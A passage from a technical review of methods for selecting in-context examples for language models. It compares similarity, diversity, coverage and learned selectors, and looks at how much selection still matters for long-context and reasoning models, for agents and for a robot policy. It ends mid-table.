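The descriptions added 2.5 to 6.9 points over nearest questions, and they helped GPT-4, the strongest model, more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. On COGS, a synthetic test of recombining familiar words and constructions, they added 15 to 17 points with one GPT-3.5-era model. The gains were only 0.6 points on BIRD, which has large real-world databases and needs outside knowledge, and 1.1 points on the maths problems of GSM8K, so both could be due to chance.

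A stronger ready-made encoder can sometimes help as much as skill descriptions. On KaggleDBQA, a small set of questions about real databases, the same model scored 24.3% with the ordinary encoder, 34.7% with skill descriptions, and 35.3% with plain questions and a larger OpenAI encoder. On Spider, the larger encoder added only one point.

The generated descriptions vary with the order of the 16 hand-written ones, so An and colleagues generated five for each question, using different orders. One variant averages the five embeddings, and another takes the highest similarity between any description of the query and any description of the example. Both often improved on the basic method, by up to 1.4 points for GPT-4 and 0.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on Spider. Cutting the hand-written descriptions from 16 to four reduced accuracy only slightly.

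### Choosing the examples as a group

Ranking examples one at a time can fill a prompt with near-copies. Maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed for document search, subtracts a penalty for resembling what is already chosen. At each step it picks the example e with the highest value of

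λ × sim(q, e) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity between e and any example already chosen)

where q is the query and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Suppose examples A, B and C have similarities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.70 to the query. A and B are almost the same (0.95), while A and C are quite different (0.20). With λ at 0.5, A goes first. For second place:

- B scores 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.035
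- C scores 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25

The method picks C second, even though B is much more similar to the query. It would pick B second only if λ were above about 0.81. At λ = 1, the method is plain nearest-neighbour selection.

*Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (Ye, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) applied this rule to examples with worked explanations. The researchers had found that a model shown some problems that need only addition and others that need only multiplication can combine the two on problems that need both. With a GPT-3 model, the rule beat random examples by 4.0 points on GSM8K, 3.9 on commonsense questions and 8.5 on natural language inference. These gains include the benefits of both relevance and variety.

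The Skill-KNN experiments compare marginal relevance with plain nearest-neighbour selection using the same OpenAI encoder. Marginal relevance did better in 29 of 32 comparisons across four models. The gain on Spider was 0.4 to 2.1 points. On one half of COGS it was 15 to 18 points, presumably because those questions combine pieces that no single neighbour contains.

Marginal relevance rewards difference whether or not the difference is useful. Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, instead look for examples that together show everything the query needs. In their illustration, the query is "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow". The two nearest examples both add a meeting with Jim tomorrow, but neither shows how to look up a manager. A request to schedule a meeting with Doug and his boss does show this step.

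The method compares texts token by token. An encoder gives every token a vector that depends on its context. For each token of the query, the program finds the best match c in an example, and the example's score is the weighted sum of these matches. Gupta and colleagues call this score BERTScore-Recall, or BSR. For a set of examples Z, each token keeps its best match anywhere in the set:

coverage(q, Z) = Σᵢ max over z in Z of c(i, z)

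where i runs over the query's tokens. Here are some invented match scores for the meeting request, with phrases in place of tokens:

| Example | "add a meeting" | "Jim" | "his manager" | "tomorrow" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: meeting with Jim tomorrow | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| B: appointment with Jim tomorrow | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| C: meeting with Doug and his boss | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

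When the examples are ranked separately, A and B come first. Together they cover 3.2, no more than A alone, while A and C cover 3.9. The program builds the set greedily, adding the example that raises coverage most at each step. When no example raises it further, the program starts a new set, and it continues until the prompt is full. A greedy search can miss the best set, but for a measure of this form there is a proven limit on how far its coverage can fall below the best possible.

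These are average scores over several semantic parsing datasets, with eight examples per prompt:

| Model | Nearest, cosine (%) | Nearest, BM25 (%) | EPR (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 28.8 | 31.2 | 38.3 | 35.8 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 38.7 | 42.8 | 48.1 | 51.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.9 | 50.3 | 47.4 | 60.1 |
| Codex | 53.4 | 60.9 | 58.5 | 70.3 |

Coverage beat cosine similarity by 7 points with GPT-Neo and 17 with Codex, without training. With Codex, ranking examples individually by BSR scored 61.2%, about the same as BM25, so the last nine points of the gain came from choosing the examples as a set. Coverage helped mostly on tests that combine familiar pieces in new ways. On one such test from SMCalFlow, Codex scored 11.9% with cosine neighbours, 29.4% with BM25 and 61.2% with coverage. On an ordinary SMCalFlow test, coverage (75.7%) and EPR (76.3%) scored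 about the same.

On simple classification, selecting for coverage can reduce accuracy. GPT-Neo scored 61.5% on SST-2 with coverage, 81.9% with cosine neighbours, 86.9% with random examples and 90.9% with examples ranked individually by BSR. After the first pick, the set method selects examples only for what is still uncovered, so it can fill the prompt with examples that have little relevance to the review as a whole. The BSR ranking also did better on MNLI, a natural language inference set, scoring 76.7% against 44.0% for cosine similarity. BSR's vectors came from a network already trained on MNLI, so its neighbours probably shared the query's label, as they did for KATE's encoder trained on SST-2.

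*Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) presents CEIL, which learns how to balance relevance and variety. It uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that gives higher probability to sets whose members are relevant to the query but different from one another. In a basic version, a pair's weight is the product of the two squared relevances and 1 − s², where s is the similarity between the two examples. With the examples from the marginal relevance calculation, A and B get a weight of 0.06, and A and C get 0.38. In Gupta's tests with Codex, CEIL averaged 64.0%, ahead of EPR but behind coverage.

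### Choosing which examples to label

Variety also matters before anyone labels the pool. Vote-k, the method that Su and colleagues used to choose 18 or 100 examples for labelling, gives each unlabelled example u the score

score(u) = Σᵥ 10^(−m(v))

The sum runs over the unlabelled examples v that have u among their 150 nearest neighbours, and m(v) is the number of v's neighbours already chosen. An example with no chosen neighbours adds 1 to the score, and each chosen neighbour divides that contribution by ten. If 40 examples have a candidate among their nearest neighbours, but 30 of them already have one chosen neighbour, the candidate scores 10 + 3 = 13. It ranks below a candidate that is a neighbour of only 20 examples in a part of the pool not yet represented, which scores 20.

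Su and colleagues then tested whether such a pool helps by itself. They labelled 100 examples, chosen by vote-k or at random, and filled the prompts with either the most similar of these or a random selection:

| Pool of 100 | Examples in the prompt | HellaSwag (%) | SST-5 (%) | MWoZ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote-k | Nearest | 70.7 | 53.0 | 51.4 |
| Random | Nearest | 65.2 | 44.2 | 47.2 |
| Vote-k | Random | 62.5 | 41.6 | 35.6 |
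| Random | Random | 63.2 | 40.6 | 43.8 |

SST-5 is a film-review sentiment task with a five-point scale, and MWoZ is the dialogue task. Choosing the pool with vote-k improved nearest-neighbour prompts by 4 to 9 points, but made random prompts no better on average and much worse on MWoZ. A varied pool contains unusual examples, which help the few queries that resemble them and are of little use to the others. Auto-CoT also uses clustering to get variety, but gives every query the same prompt.

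Vote-k's second stage, which runs the language model on every candidate, may not be worth the extra computation. A version without that stage was more than ten times faster and scored 1.1 to 1.2 points lower on the three tasks. On HellaSwag, the benefit also shrank with the larger model, from 7.5 points with GPT-Neo to 2.6 with GPT-3.

### Predicting usefulness directly

Two papers from 2026 select examples using a prediction instead of raw similarity. *Meta-Sel* (Wang and Jia, 2026) predicts whether an example has the same label as the query, a form of answer-aware selection that takes little compute. It fits a logistic regression to 18,000 pairs of training examples, each marked as matching or not. The inputs are the pair's word-overlap similarity (the cosine between word-frequency vectors) and the ratio of the two texts' lengths. For a new query, it scores every example in the pool and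 selects the top five.

They tested it on intent classification, where a model must decide what a user wants. Banking77 has 77 possible intents and CLINC150 has 150.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Banking77, random (%) | Banking77, Meta-Sel (%) | CLINC150, random (%) | CLINC150, Meta-Sel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 54.0 | 80.0 | 66.2 | 79.0 |
| Llama 2 | 7 | 2.1 | 81.1 | 8.0 | 48.4 |
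| Qwen3 | 8 | 60.6 | 90.1 | 67.6 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 67.3 | 87.9 | 77.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 83.9 | 92.3 | 91.6 | 84.6 |

Wang and Jia conclude that good selection helps small models most. The two largest models did gain least, but Llama 2 gained by far the most, and it is the oldest model in the table, not the smallest, so a model's age may matter as much as its size.

The table also provides little evidence on whether Meta-Sel beats plain neighbours. Its fitted weight on similarity was between 6.5 and 16.9, and its weight on length was below 0.15 in absolute value, so it ranks examples almost exactly as word-overlap similarity does. In an ablation with Qwen3 on 500 Banking77 queries, similarity alone scored 91.9% and the full method 92.3%, a difference of two questions. Nearly all of the gain over random examples therefore comes from ordinary similarity.

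On CLINC150 with GPT-OSS, Meta-Sel scored seven points below random examples. Wang and Jia attribute this to nearly synonymous intents. "Set a reminder" and "set a timer" look alike but have different labels, so similar examples can lead a strong model away from an answer it would otherwise get right. This is plausible, but resemblance may not be the whole cause, because a selector designed for variety did even worse, at 79.5%, as did three selectors trained by reinforcement learning, at 78% to 80%. Counting how often the wrong answers repeated a label from the prompt would help settle the question.

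*Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) proposed predicting whether a whole prompt will succeed. Its system, DiSP, draws random sets containing one example per class until a classifier predicts that a set will work.

The training data come from running the target model on each training query with many random example sets and recording how often it answers correctly. If a query's success rate is ρ, K random sets include at least one that works with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴷ. With ten sets, this probability is 89% for ρ = 0.2 but 18% for ρ = 0.02, where further sampling is mostly wasted. DiSP therefore sorts queries into four levels of difficulty. One small classifier predicts a new query's level, and another, chosen for that level, judges the sets. For the hardest level, DiSP skips the judging, uses one random set and flags the answer as risky.

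The success rates also show how much room there is for selection. These are the shares of test queries for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, with the two middle levels combined:

| Task | Right with almost any set (%) | Depends on the set (%) | Wrong with almost any set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (question types) | 64.4 | 28.1 | 7.4 |
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| SST-5 | 43.7 | 17.9 | 38.4 |
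| AG News | 81.5 | 6.6 | 11.9 |
| MNLI | 62.9 | 11.2 | 25.8 |

On SST-2, the result depends on which random set of examples the model sees for fewer than one query in a hundred, so a selector has almost nothing to improve. The boundaries between the columns' categories are not exact, though, since DiSP scored 89.7% on AG News, slightly more than the sum of the first two columns.

Averaged over the five tasks, DiSP scored 77.6% with Llama 3, against 73.3% for random sets and 74.8% for BM25. With Qwen2.5, DiSP scored 82.9%, random sets 77.8% and BM25 80.5%. The baseline scores are multiples of about one in 150, which implies that each test set has about 150 questions. If two methods get different marks on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so DiSP's lead of 2.4 to 2.8 points over BM25 is some evidence that it's better, but could be due to chance.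 With both models, BM25 had a higher average than all three trained selectors in the comparison.

### What the improvements cost

All of these methods need a labelled pool. They differ in what else they need and in how well the preparation carries over to a new model or task:

| Method | Preparation | Extra work for each query | When to prepare again |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | 50 scoring runs per training example, then training two encoders | None beyond an ordinary search | New task, and perhaps a new model |
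| Skill-KNN | 16 written descriptions, then one or more model calls per pool example | One or more model calls | New kind of task |
| Marginal relevance | None | Comparisons among the chosen examples | Never |
| Coverage | A vector for every token in the pool | Comparison with every token in the pool | Never |
| Meta-Sel | Fitting a two-input classifier | A word-overlap search | New set of labels |
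| DiSP | Many runs of the target model per training query | A few classifier runs | New model, pool or prompt format |

EPR runs a small model 50 times for each of BREAK's 44,000 training examples, or 2.2 million times in total. The runs are short, but someone who changes tasks often would have to repeat them. Skill-KNN with five descriptions per question needs about 40,000 calls to cover Spider's 7,000 training and 1,034 test questions. Coverage needs no language model calls, but it makes many more comparisons as queries and examples get longer, so it is impractical for long documents.

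The evidence on transfer between models is mixed. When Rubin and colleagues trained EPR with GPT-Neo and gave the prompts to GPT-J, GPT-3 and Codex, it beat BM25 by 5 to 11 points. Using Codex itself to score the candidates made no difference. In Gupta's tests, EPR trained with the same small model fell behind BM25 with Codex and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results agree better if we exclude tests that combine pieces in new ways, since Gupta also found that EPR beat BM25 by 11 points with Codex on the ordinary SMCalFlow test. On GSM8K, however, EPR scored 61.7%, below cosine neighbours at 64.0%. GPT-Neo can't solve those problems itself, so its probabilities probably contain little information about which examples would help a model that can.

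DiSP's classifiers are designed for a single model. With Llama 3, 25.8% of MNLI queries failed with almost any random set of examples, but with Qwen2.5 only 9.9% did, so a difficulty level learned for one model can be wrong for another. The classifiers are easier to share across tasks. A single set trained on all five tasks lost less than a point on easy queries, but 3 to 9 points on the hardest level that DiSP still tries to judge.

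In *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a selector, then tested whether it transferred to new tasks and other models. The selector chooses one set of four examples for a whole task and is rewarded for how much each added example raises GPT-2's accuracy. On tasks it had trained on, accuracy averaged 71.4%, compared with 59.6% for random examples. On new tasks it averaged 65.4%, which was 5.8 points above random examples but only 1.9 above a method that just reorders random examples. The gain shrank to about one point on the smallest GPT-3 model and was inconsistent on the next two sizes.

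The same experiments included a much simpler method that drew ten random sets of four examples, tried each on 100 labelled questions and kept the best. It needed no training and averaged 72.5%, slightly more than the trained selector.

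## Does selection still matter for long contexts and strong reasoning models?

Selection mattered for GPT-3 partly because most of the example pool could not fit within its short input limit. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, accepts two million tokens, enough to hold the whole pool for many tasks. Newer models also answer many questions correctly without any examples. Both changes reduce the benefit of selecting examples, and experiments since 2024 have measured by how much.

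### Chosen against random examples in long prompts

Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, compared four selection methods with random selection on 18 datasets: six for translation from English, three for summarisation, four for reasoning and five for classification. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, which accepts 128,000 tokens. The random baseline drew one set of examples and used it for every query. The four methods were:

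- Relevance: the nearest examples by embedding, chosen anew for each query.
- Diversity: one example from the centre of each k-means cluster.
- Curriculum: examples in order from easiest to hardest, as rated by a language model.
- Hard: only the difficult examples.

Three models and 18 datasets give 54 comparisons per method. The table counts how often each method beat random selection in a t-test at the 95% level:

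| Method | Translation (of 18) | Summarisation (of 9) | Reasoning (of 12) | Classification (of 15) | Total (of 54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Diversity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Curriculum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Selecting by relevance produced slightly more significant wins than the one or two in 54 expected by chance, mostly on classification. The lack of a significant win doesn't prove that a method had no effect, though. Translation and summarisation had only three runs per method, so a standard t-test would detect a gap only if it were more than about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs.

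The gains from selection were small. On the 15 datasets other than summarisation, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 57.4 with random examples and 58.6 with the best selection method for each dataset. That comparison favours selection, because the best method was chosen after the results were known. Three newer selection methods did no better, and sorting the examples by similarity to the query made no difference.

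Baek and colleagues found that the number of examples mattered more than how they were selected. Selecting examples by relevance did particularly well when the prompt held only a few, but its lead shrank as they added more.

### Why random examples catch up

Baek and colleagues explain the shrinking advantage of careful selection by coverage. They treated each example's embedding as a point and measured the convex hull of the points in the prompt. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. The hull of 64 examples had more than 80% of the volume of the full dataset's hull in almost every case, whichever method had chosen them. If any 64 examples cover most of the data, choosing them carefully adds little.

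This is a weak argument, because the hull depends only on the outermost points. On a line, examples at 0 and 100 span the whole range, but a query at 50 has no close neighbour. Also, 64 points enclose no volume in a space of more than 63 dimensions. Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, so the calculation presumably used a compressed version.

Label coverage gives a simpler explanation for classification. Clinic-150, a set of user requests, has 151 labels. If all are equally common, 64 random examples cover about 52 of them, so about two in three queries have no example with the right label in the prompt. A thousand random examples cover nearly all the labels. Retrieval can put the right label in the prompt with far fewer examples.

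Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found this pattern. They tested versions of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights and different input limits, drawing examples either at random or with BM25. These are the accuracies with as many examples as each experiment allowed:

| Dataset | Labels | 4,000-token limit, random (%) | 4,000-token limit, BM25 (%) | 80,000-token limit, random (%) | 80,000-token limit, BM25 (%) |
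|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 80.5 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 92.7 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 81.4 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 92.4 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 93.8 |

Retrieval led by 5 to 36 points with the short limit and by 2.6 to 5 points with the long one. On Banking-77, its lead fell from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500. The smallest lead Bertsch and colleagues report at the longest contexts is 1.8 points, with 2,000 examples on TREC. Each test set has only 250 questions, so any single gap of this size could be chance, but retrieval leads on all five datasets in the table.

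Pool sizes help explain why, at the longest contexts, similarity selection keeps a smaller lead over random selection on TREC than on Banking-77. TREC's pool has 5,452 examples, so 2,000 random ones almost always include at least one of the query's ten nearest neighbours. Banking-77's pool has 10,003, and 1,500 random examples miss all ten for about one query in five. When the prompt holds the entire pool, every method selects the same examples.

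Bertsch and colleagues suggest that with so many examples, the model's own attention picks out the relevant ones. To test this, they let each demonstration attend only to nearby demonstrations, while the query could attend to all of them. Accuracy stayed nearly the same. The benefit of a long prompt therefore seems to come from giving the query more examples to attend to, and very little from comparing examples with one another.

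The two studies agree that selection's advantage shrinks as prompts grow, but they disagree about how much remains. Baek and colleagues attribute selection's lead in the Llama-2 results to the models' limited context, but those prompts held up to 2,000 examples, far more than 64. Differences in model and task are more likely causes. Both studies used Banking-77, where the best selection method raised Gemini 1.5 Pro only from 87.8% to 88.6%. The comparison is rough because the studies may have used different pools and test questions.

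### What a changing prompt costs

A fixed set of examples can save computation. As a model reads a prompt, it computes vectors called keys and values for every token, which it uses to process later tokens. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the system can reuse the stored vectors. Changing one token near the start makes the stored vectors after it unusable, so a set of examples chosen for each query has to be processed every time.

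Baek and colleagues compare the work of processing new examples with that of reusing stored ones, where n is the number of tokens in the examples and k is the number in the query. Processing new examples takes work proportional to n², because each token attends to those before it. With stored examples, the model processes only the query's tokens, which takes work proportional to k × n, a reduction by a factor of n/k. On Banking-77, 1,500 examples come to about 41,000 tokens. If a query is as long as the average example, 27 tokens, reusing a fixed set takes roughly 1,500 times less of this work per query.

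A fixed set of examples has a smaller advantage in price. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* (2026), storing a prompt's opening text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs less than the normal price. If reading costs less than three quarters of the normal price, a fixed set is cheaper from the second query onwards than a set of the same size that changes with each query. The saving also depends on steady traffic, because stored text expires. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* (2026) tells developers to set the storage time to 30 minutes.

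But retrieved sets can be smaller than cached ones. In the Llama-2 results, 4,000 tokens of retrieved examples averaged 86.6% across the five datasets, while much longer prompts of random examples averaged 86.3%. A cached set of 41,000 tokens would match the price of 4,000 uncached tokens only if cached tokens cost about a tenth of the normal rate. Caching is therefore a much stronger argument against retrieving hundreds of examples for each query than against retrieving ten.

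### When more examples lower accuracy

Filling the whole context with examples can also hurt performance. Baek and colleagues kept doubling the number of examples, repeating them once a dataset ran out, and performance generally began to fall when the prompt took up more than a quarter of the model's context limit. The drop was largest on one summarisation task and on reasoning tasks such as tracking objects.

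Some models get worse long before that. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) call this over-prompting in *The Few-shot Dilemma*. They asked seven models to classify software requirements as functional (what a program must do) or non-functional (qualities such as speed and security). They chose up to 160 examples at random, by embedding similarity, or by TF-IDF, a word-overlap measure that, like BM25, gives more weight to rare words.

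Almost every model did best with examples chosen by TF-IDF. With this method on PURE, the larger dataset, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. On PROMISE, the smaller dataset, Llama 3.2 3B was the only model that did best with random examples, and with more than 20 examples it either guessed or gave the same label every time.

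Tang and colleagues attribute the turning point to each model's ability to handle long inputs and to the relevance of the examples. Most of these models can't have run out of context. Sentences in PURE average about 15 words, so 160 of them make roughly 2,400 words, a few per cent of a 128,000-token limit. With TF-IDF, later examples are less like the query than earlier ones, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of falling relevance.

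The number of labels probably explains why Bertsch and colleagues saw accuracy keep rising with hundreds of examples. Twenty examples cover both classes of PURE many times but leave out most of Clinic-150's 151 labels. Strong models may need fewer examples even on Clinic-150, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 soon levelled off, although further examples kept reducing the number of invalid labels.

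Example order can also hurt performance in a long prompt. Random reshuffling changed less than half as many answers with 1,000 examples as with 10. But when Bertsch and colleagues grouped examples by label, a Llama-2 model with a 32,000-token limit lost 25.7 points on Clinic-150 with 1,169 examples. Large labelled sets are often sorted by class, so it is safer to shuffle them before copying them into a prompt.

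### Medical exams, from GPT-4 to o1

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, used nearest neighbours in one of the best-known prompting methods, Medprompt. They wanted GPT-4 to answer medical exam questions without medical fine-tuning. Medprompt works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a chain of reasoning and an answer for every training question. If the answer is wrong, the system discards the question.
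2. An OpenAI encoder embeds the remaining questions.
3. For each new question, the system retrieves the five nearest by cosine similarity, with their reasoning and answers.
4. GPT-4 answers five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

The check in step 1 addresses a problem Zhang and colleagues found with arithmetic, where similar questions passed on GPT-3's mistakes. The check isn't perfect, since faulty reasoning can still end in the right answer.

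Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* (2023) gives the accuracy after each addition on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.7 | – |
| Random examples | 83.9 | 2.2 |
| Random examples with reasoning | 87.3 | 3.4 |
| Nearest examples with reasoning | 88.4 | 1.1 |
| The same, with a vote over shuffled options | 90.2 | 1.8 |

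Choosing examples by similarity added 1.1 points, or about 14 questions. If the two prompts gave different results on a tenth of the questions, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The order in which components were added also affects how much each appears to contribute. Medprompt's success is therefore better evidence for including reasoning than for retrieving neighbours.

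A year later, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with no examples. It also beat GPT-4 with Medprompt on most of the other benchmarks, but scored lower on the clinical knowledge part of MMLU, with 93.6% against 95.8%.

When Nori and colleagues added five examples to o1-preview's MedQA prompt, accuracy fell significantly. Across all the benchmarks, the effect of examples varied, but they lowered accuracy on average, while voting over several runs always helped. They suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model.

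That explanation is hard to assess. In the template, the answer came straight after the question, without Medprompt's written reasoning, and the experiment didn't compare similar examples with random ones. MedQA also contains some wrong or ambiguous questions, so a model at 96% may have had little room to improve. The test shows that five plain examples didn't help o1-preview on average, which is narrower than the paper's suggestion that in-context learning may no longer work for reasoning models.

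### Worked examples in mathematics

Models can stop benefiting from examples even without special training in long reasoning. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested open models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. They retrieved eight worked examples in seven ways, including plain nearest neighbours, random selection, marginal relevance and a version of vote-k. For recent models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, nearly every method scored about the same as, or lower than, a prompt with only an instruction to reason step by step. Using four or six examples added at most 0.2 points on GSM8K, which is within the noise.

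Earlier comparisons may have overstated the benefit of examples because of how they scored answers. Popular GSM8K scoring software takes the last number in the output as the answer. Without examples, a model often puts its answer in a marked box, as instructed, and other numbers can follow it. Examples ending in "So the answer is..." avoid this problem. When Cheng and colleagues read the number from the box instead, the zero-shot prompt beat all the others, so in this case the examples had mostly taught the models where to put the answer.

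Better examples helped only a little. Examples with solutions written by the stronger models Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1 generally worked better than the standard ones, but they rarely beat the zero-shot prompt. Damaging the examples, for instance by replacing half of their words with "XXX", did little harm to performance in most settings. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore examples.

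One of their own results suggests that examples still have an effect. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights got 91 questions wrong both with and without examples, 92 only without them and 91 only with them. Adding examples changed the outcome on 183 of the 1,319 questions, about one in seven, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Some of those changes would follow from any change to the prompt, but a model that ignored its examples entirely would have made the same mistakes each time.

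Older and weaker models did benefit from worked examples. Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), Llama-2 (7 billion) and the original Qwen (7 billion) were all much more accurate with them. Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) was not, although it is far smaller than Llama-2 and the original Qwen. Training therefore seems to matter more than size, as it did in the Meta-Sel results, where the oldest model gained the most.

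These tests cover only mathematics, which recent models are trained heavily on, and the models tested date from 2023 and 2024. Strong models of late 2026 are even better at such problems, so eight school-maths examples are unlikely to help them.

### What developers now advise

Evidence on the newest commercial models comes mainly from their developers. In 2024, Anthropic told Claude users "More examples = better performance, especially for complex tasks." Its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, presents examples mainly as a way to control format, tone and structure. It recommends examples that closely match the intended use and vary enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns. Another version of the guide suggests three to five examples. This is advice for a fixed set of examples, since they have to match the application, not each query.

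In one guide, Anthropic says that examples are not always necessary, and warns that Claude 4.x and similar models pay very close attention to the details of examples. An accidental feature of an example, such as its length, could therefore carry over into every answer.

OpenAI recommends using examples more sparingly. For its o-series reasoning models, it advised starting without examples and adding them as needed, The Decoder reported. Its GPT-5.6 guide recommends removing repeated instructions and examples. OpenAI advises keeping an example if it encodes a product requirement or corrects a measured gap. In a sample of the company's internal coding tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut tokens by 41–66%. Those prompts also had simpler instructions and tool descriptions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of examples. None of the tests examined choosing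 examples by similarity.

The GPT-6.2 guide gives sample instructions for problems such as stopping a task too early, but it doesn't recommend adding solved examples. For visual design, though, OpenAI suggests including a reference image, because it can convey details that are hard to put into words.

The same reasoning applies to an unusual report layout or a house style, which is often easier to show than to describe. A few fixed examples are enough, since the format is the same for every query.

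None of this guidance includes tests of retrieval. Published comparisons of similar and random examples mostly use models from 2025 or earlier, so there are few measurements of how much choosing similar examples helps the strongest models of late 2026.

### Private labels, rare languages and small models

Choosing examples for each query helps most when the model lacks information the task requires and the prompt can't hold all of it. For example, a company may sort its support tickets into 150 categories of its own, which no model has seen in training. Retrieval can show the model the few categories that similar tickets received, as it did for the Llama-2 models on Clinic-150.

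Labels with public meanings are harder to redefine through examples. PROMISE has 12 classes based on an older version of a software quality standard. With examples chosen by TF-IDF, GPT-4o scored 76% on it in weighted F1 (an average that counts common classes more), while DeepSeek-V3 scored 92%. After Tang and colleagues relabelled the data to match the current standard, GPT-4o reached 90.5%. They think the model had learned the newer definitions in training. The relabelled set also has only nine classes, which makes it easier, so the new definitions may explain only part of the gain. All the models peaked with fewer examples on the relabelled data, which fits the idea that examples matter less when the labels mean what the model expects. A user with unusual definitions should probably include them in the prompt along with the examples.

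In translation into languages with little training text, by contrast, adding examples helps but choosing among them does not. Translating English to Northern Kurdish, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 43.9 on chrF, which measures character overlap with a human translation, with random examples and 44.3 with the best selection method. Baek and colleagues then had the model write 3,000 new examples, kept the half it rated highest and added them to the real ones, which raised the score to 46.9. For Bemba and Ewe, the extra examples raised scores by nearly two points each, while selection did not improve them.

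Example quality still matters for such languages. When Baek and colleagues swapped the outputs of some examples, performance held up fairly well while fewer than a quarter were wrong, then dropped, most of all for languages such as Bemba and Ewe. The synthetic examples were also poorer than the originals, giving lower average scores on translation, reasoning and classification when each set was used alone.

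Small models benefit most from a few well-chosen examples. On the two-class version of PROMISE, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) reached a weighted F1 of 95% with 10 to 20 examples chosen by TF-IDF. DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) also reached 95%, and the best fine-tuned model reached 94%. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) reached only 48% on the same task, so a model can be too small for this to work.

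## What happens when retrieved examples guide agents and graders?

In nearly all the tests so far, the model gave only one answer. An agent takes a series of actions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. A retrieved example can therefore closely match the current situation and still lead to a bad position later. Suppose a robot has to put a bottle on a rack, and the closest recording shows someone picking up an identical bottle by the neck. The grip works at first, but twenty steps later the bottle hangs at an angle that doesn't fit the rack. A recording with a better grip would have been more useful, even if the table looked different.

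Small harms also add up over a long task. If all 50 steps of a task have to go right, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 60% of its tasks. At 98% per step, it completes 36%.

### A robot with similar and useful demonstrations

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, measured similarity and usefulness separately for a robot policy, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They left the policy's 2.9 billion weights unchanged and tested it on simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Each task had 20 recorded demonstrations. At every step, the system finds the four recorded frames whose embeddings are nearest to that of the current camera image and places them before that image, each with the action taken at that moment. This is KATE's procedure with images and movements in place of questions and answers.

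The policy relies heavily on these recorded demonstrations. On 12 tasks from its training, it succeeded 87.9% of the time when given demonstrations of the same task and 1.7% of the time when given demonstrations of a different task.

To find out which demonstrations helped, the researchers did the following for each task:

1. Draw 60 random pools of five demonstrations from the 20.
2. Run the policy ten times with each pool, from ten different starting positions, and record the success rate.
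3. Fit a usefulness score uᵢ for each demonstration i, so that the success rate with pool S ≈ a + Σ uᵢ, where a is a constant and the sum runs over the five demonstrations in S.
4. Build a pool from the five highest scores and test it from 40 new starting positions.

Each demonstration appears in about 15 of the 60 pools, so its score is based on the difference between about 150 runs with it and about 450 without it. The comparison pool held the five demonstrations with a frame most like the robot's first view of the scene.

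| Pool of five | 7 main tasks (%) | 12 further tasks (%) | All 19 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
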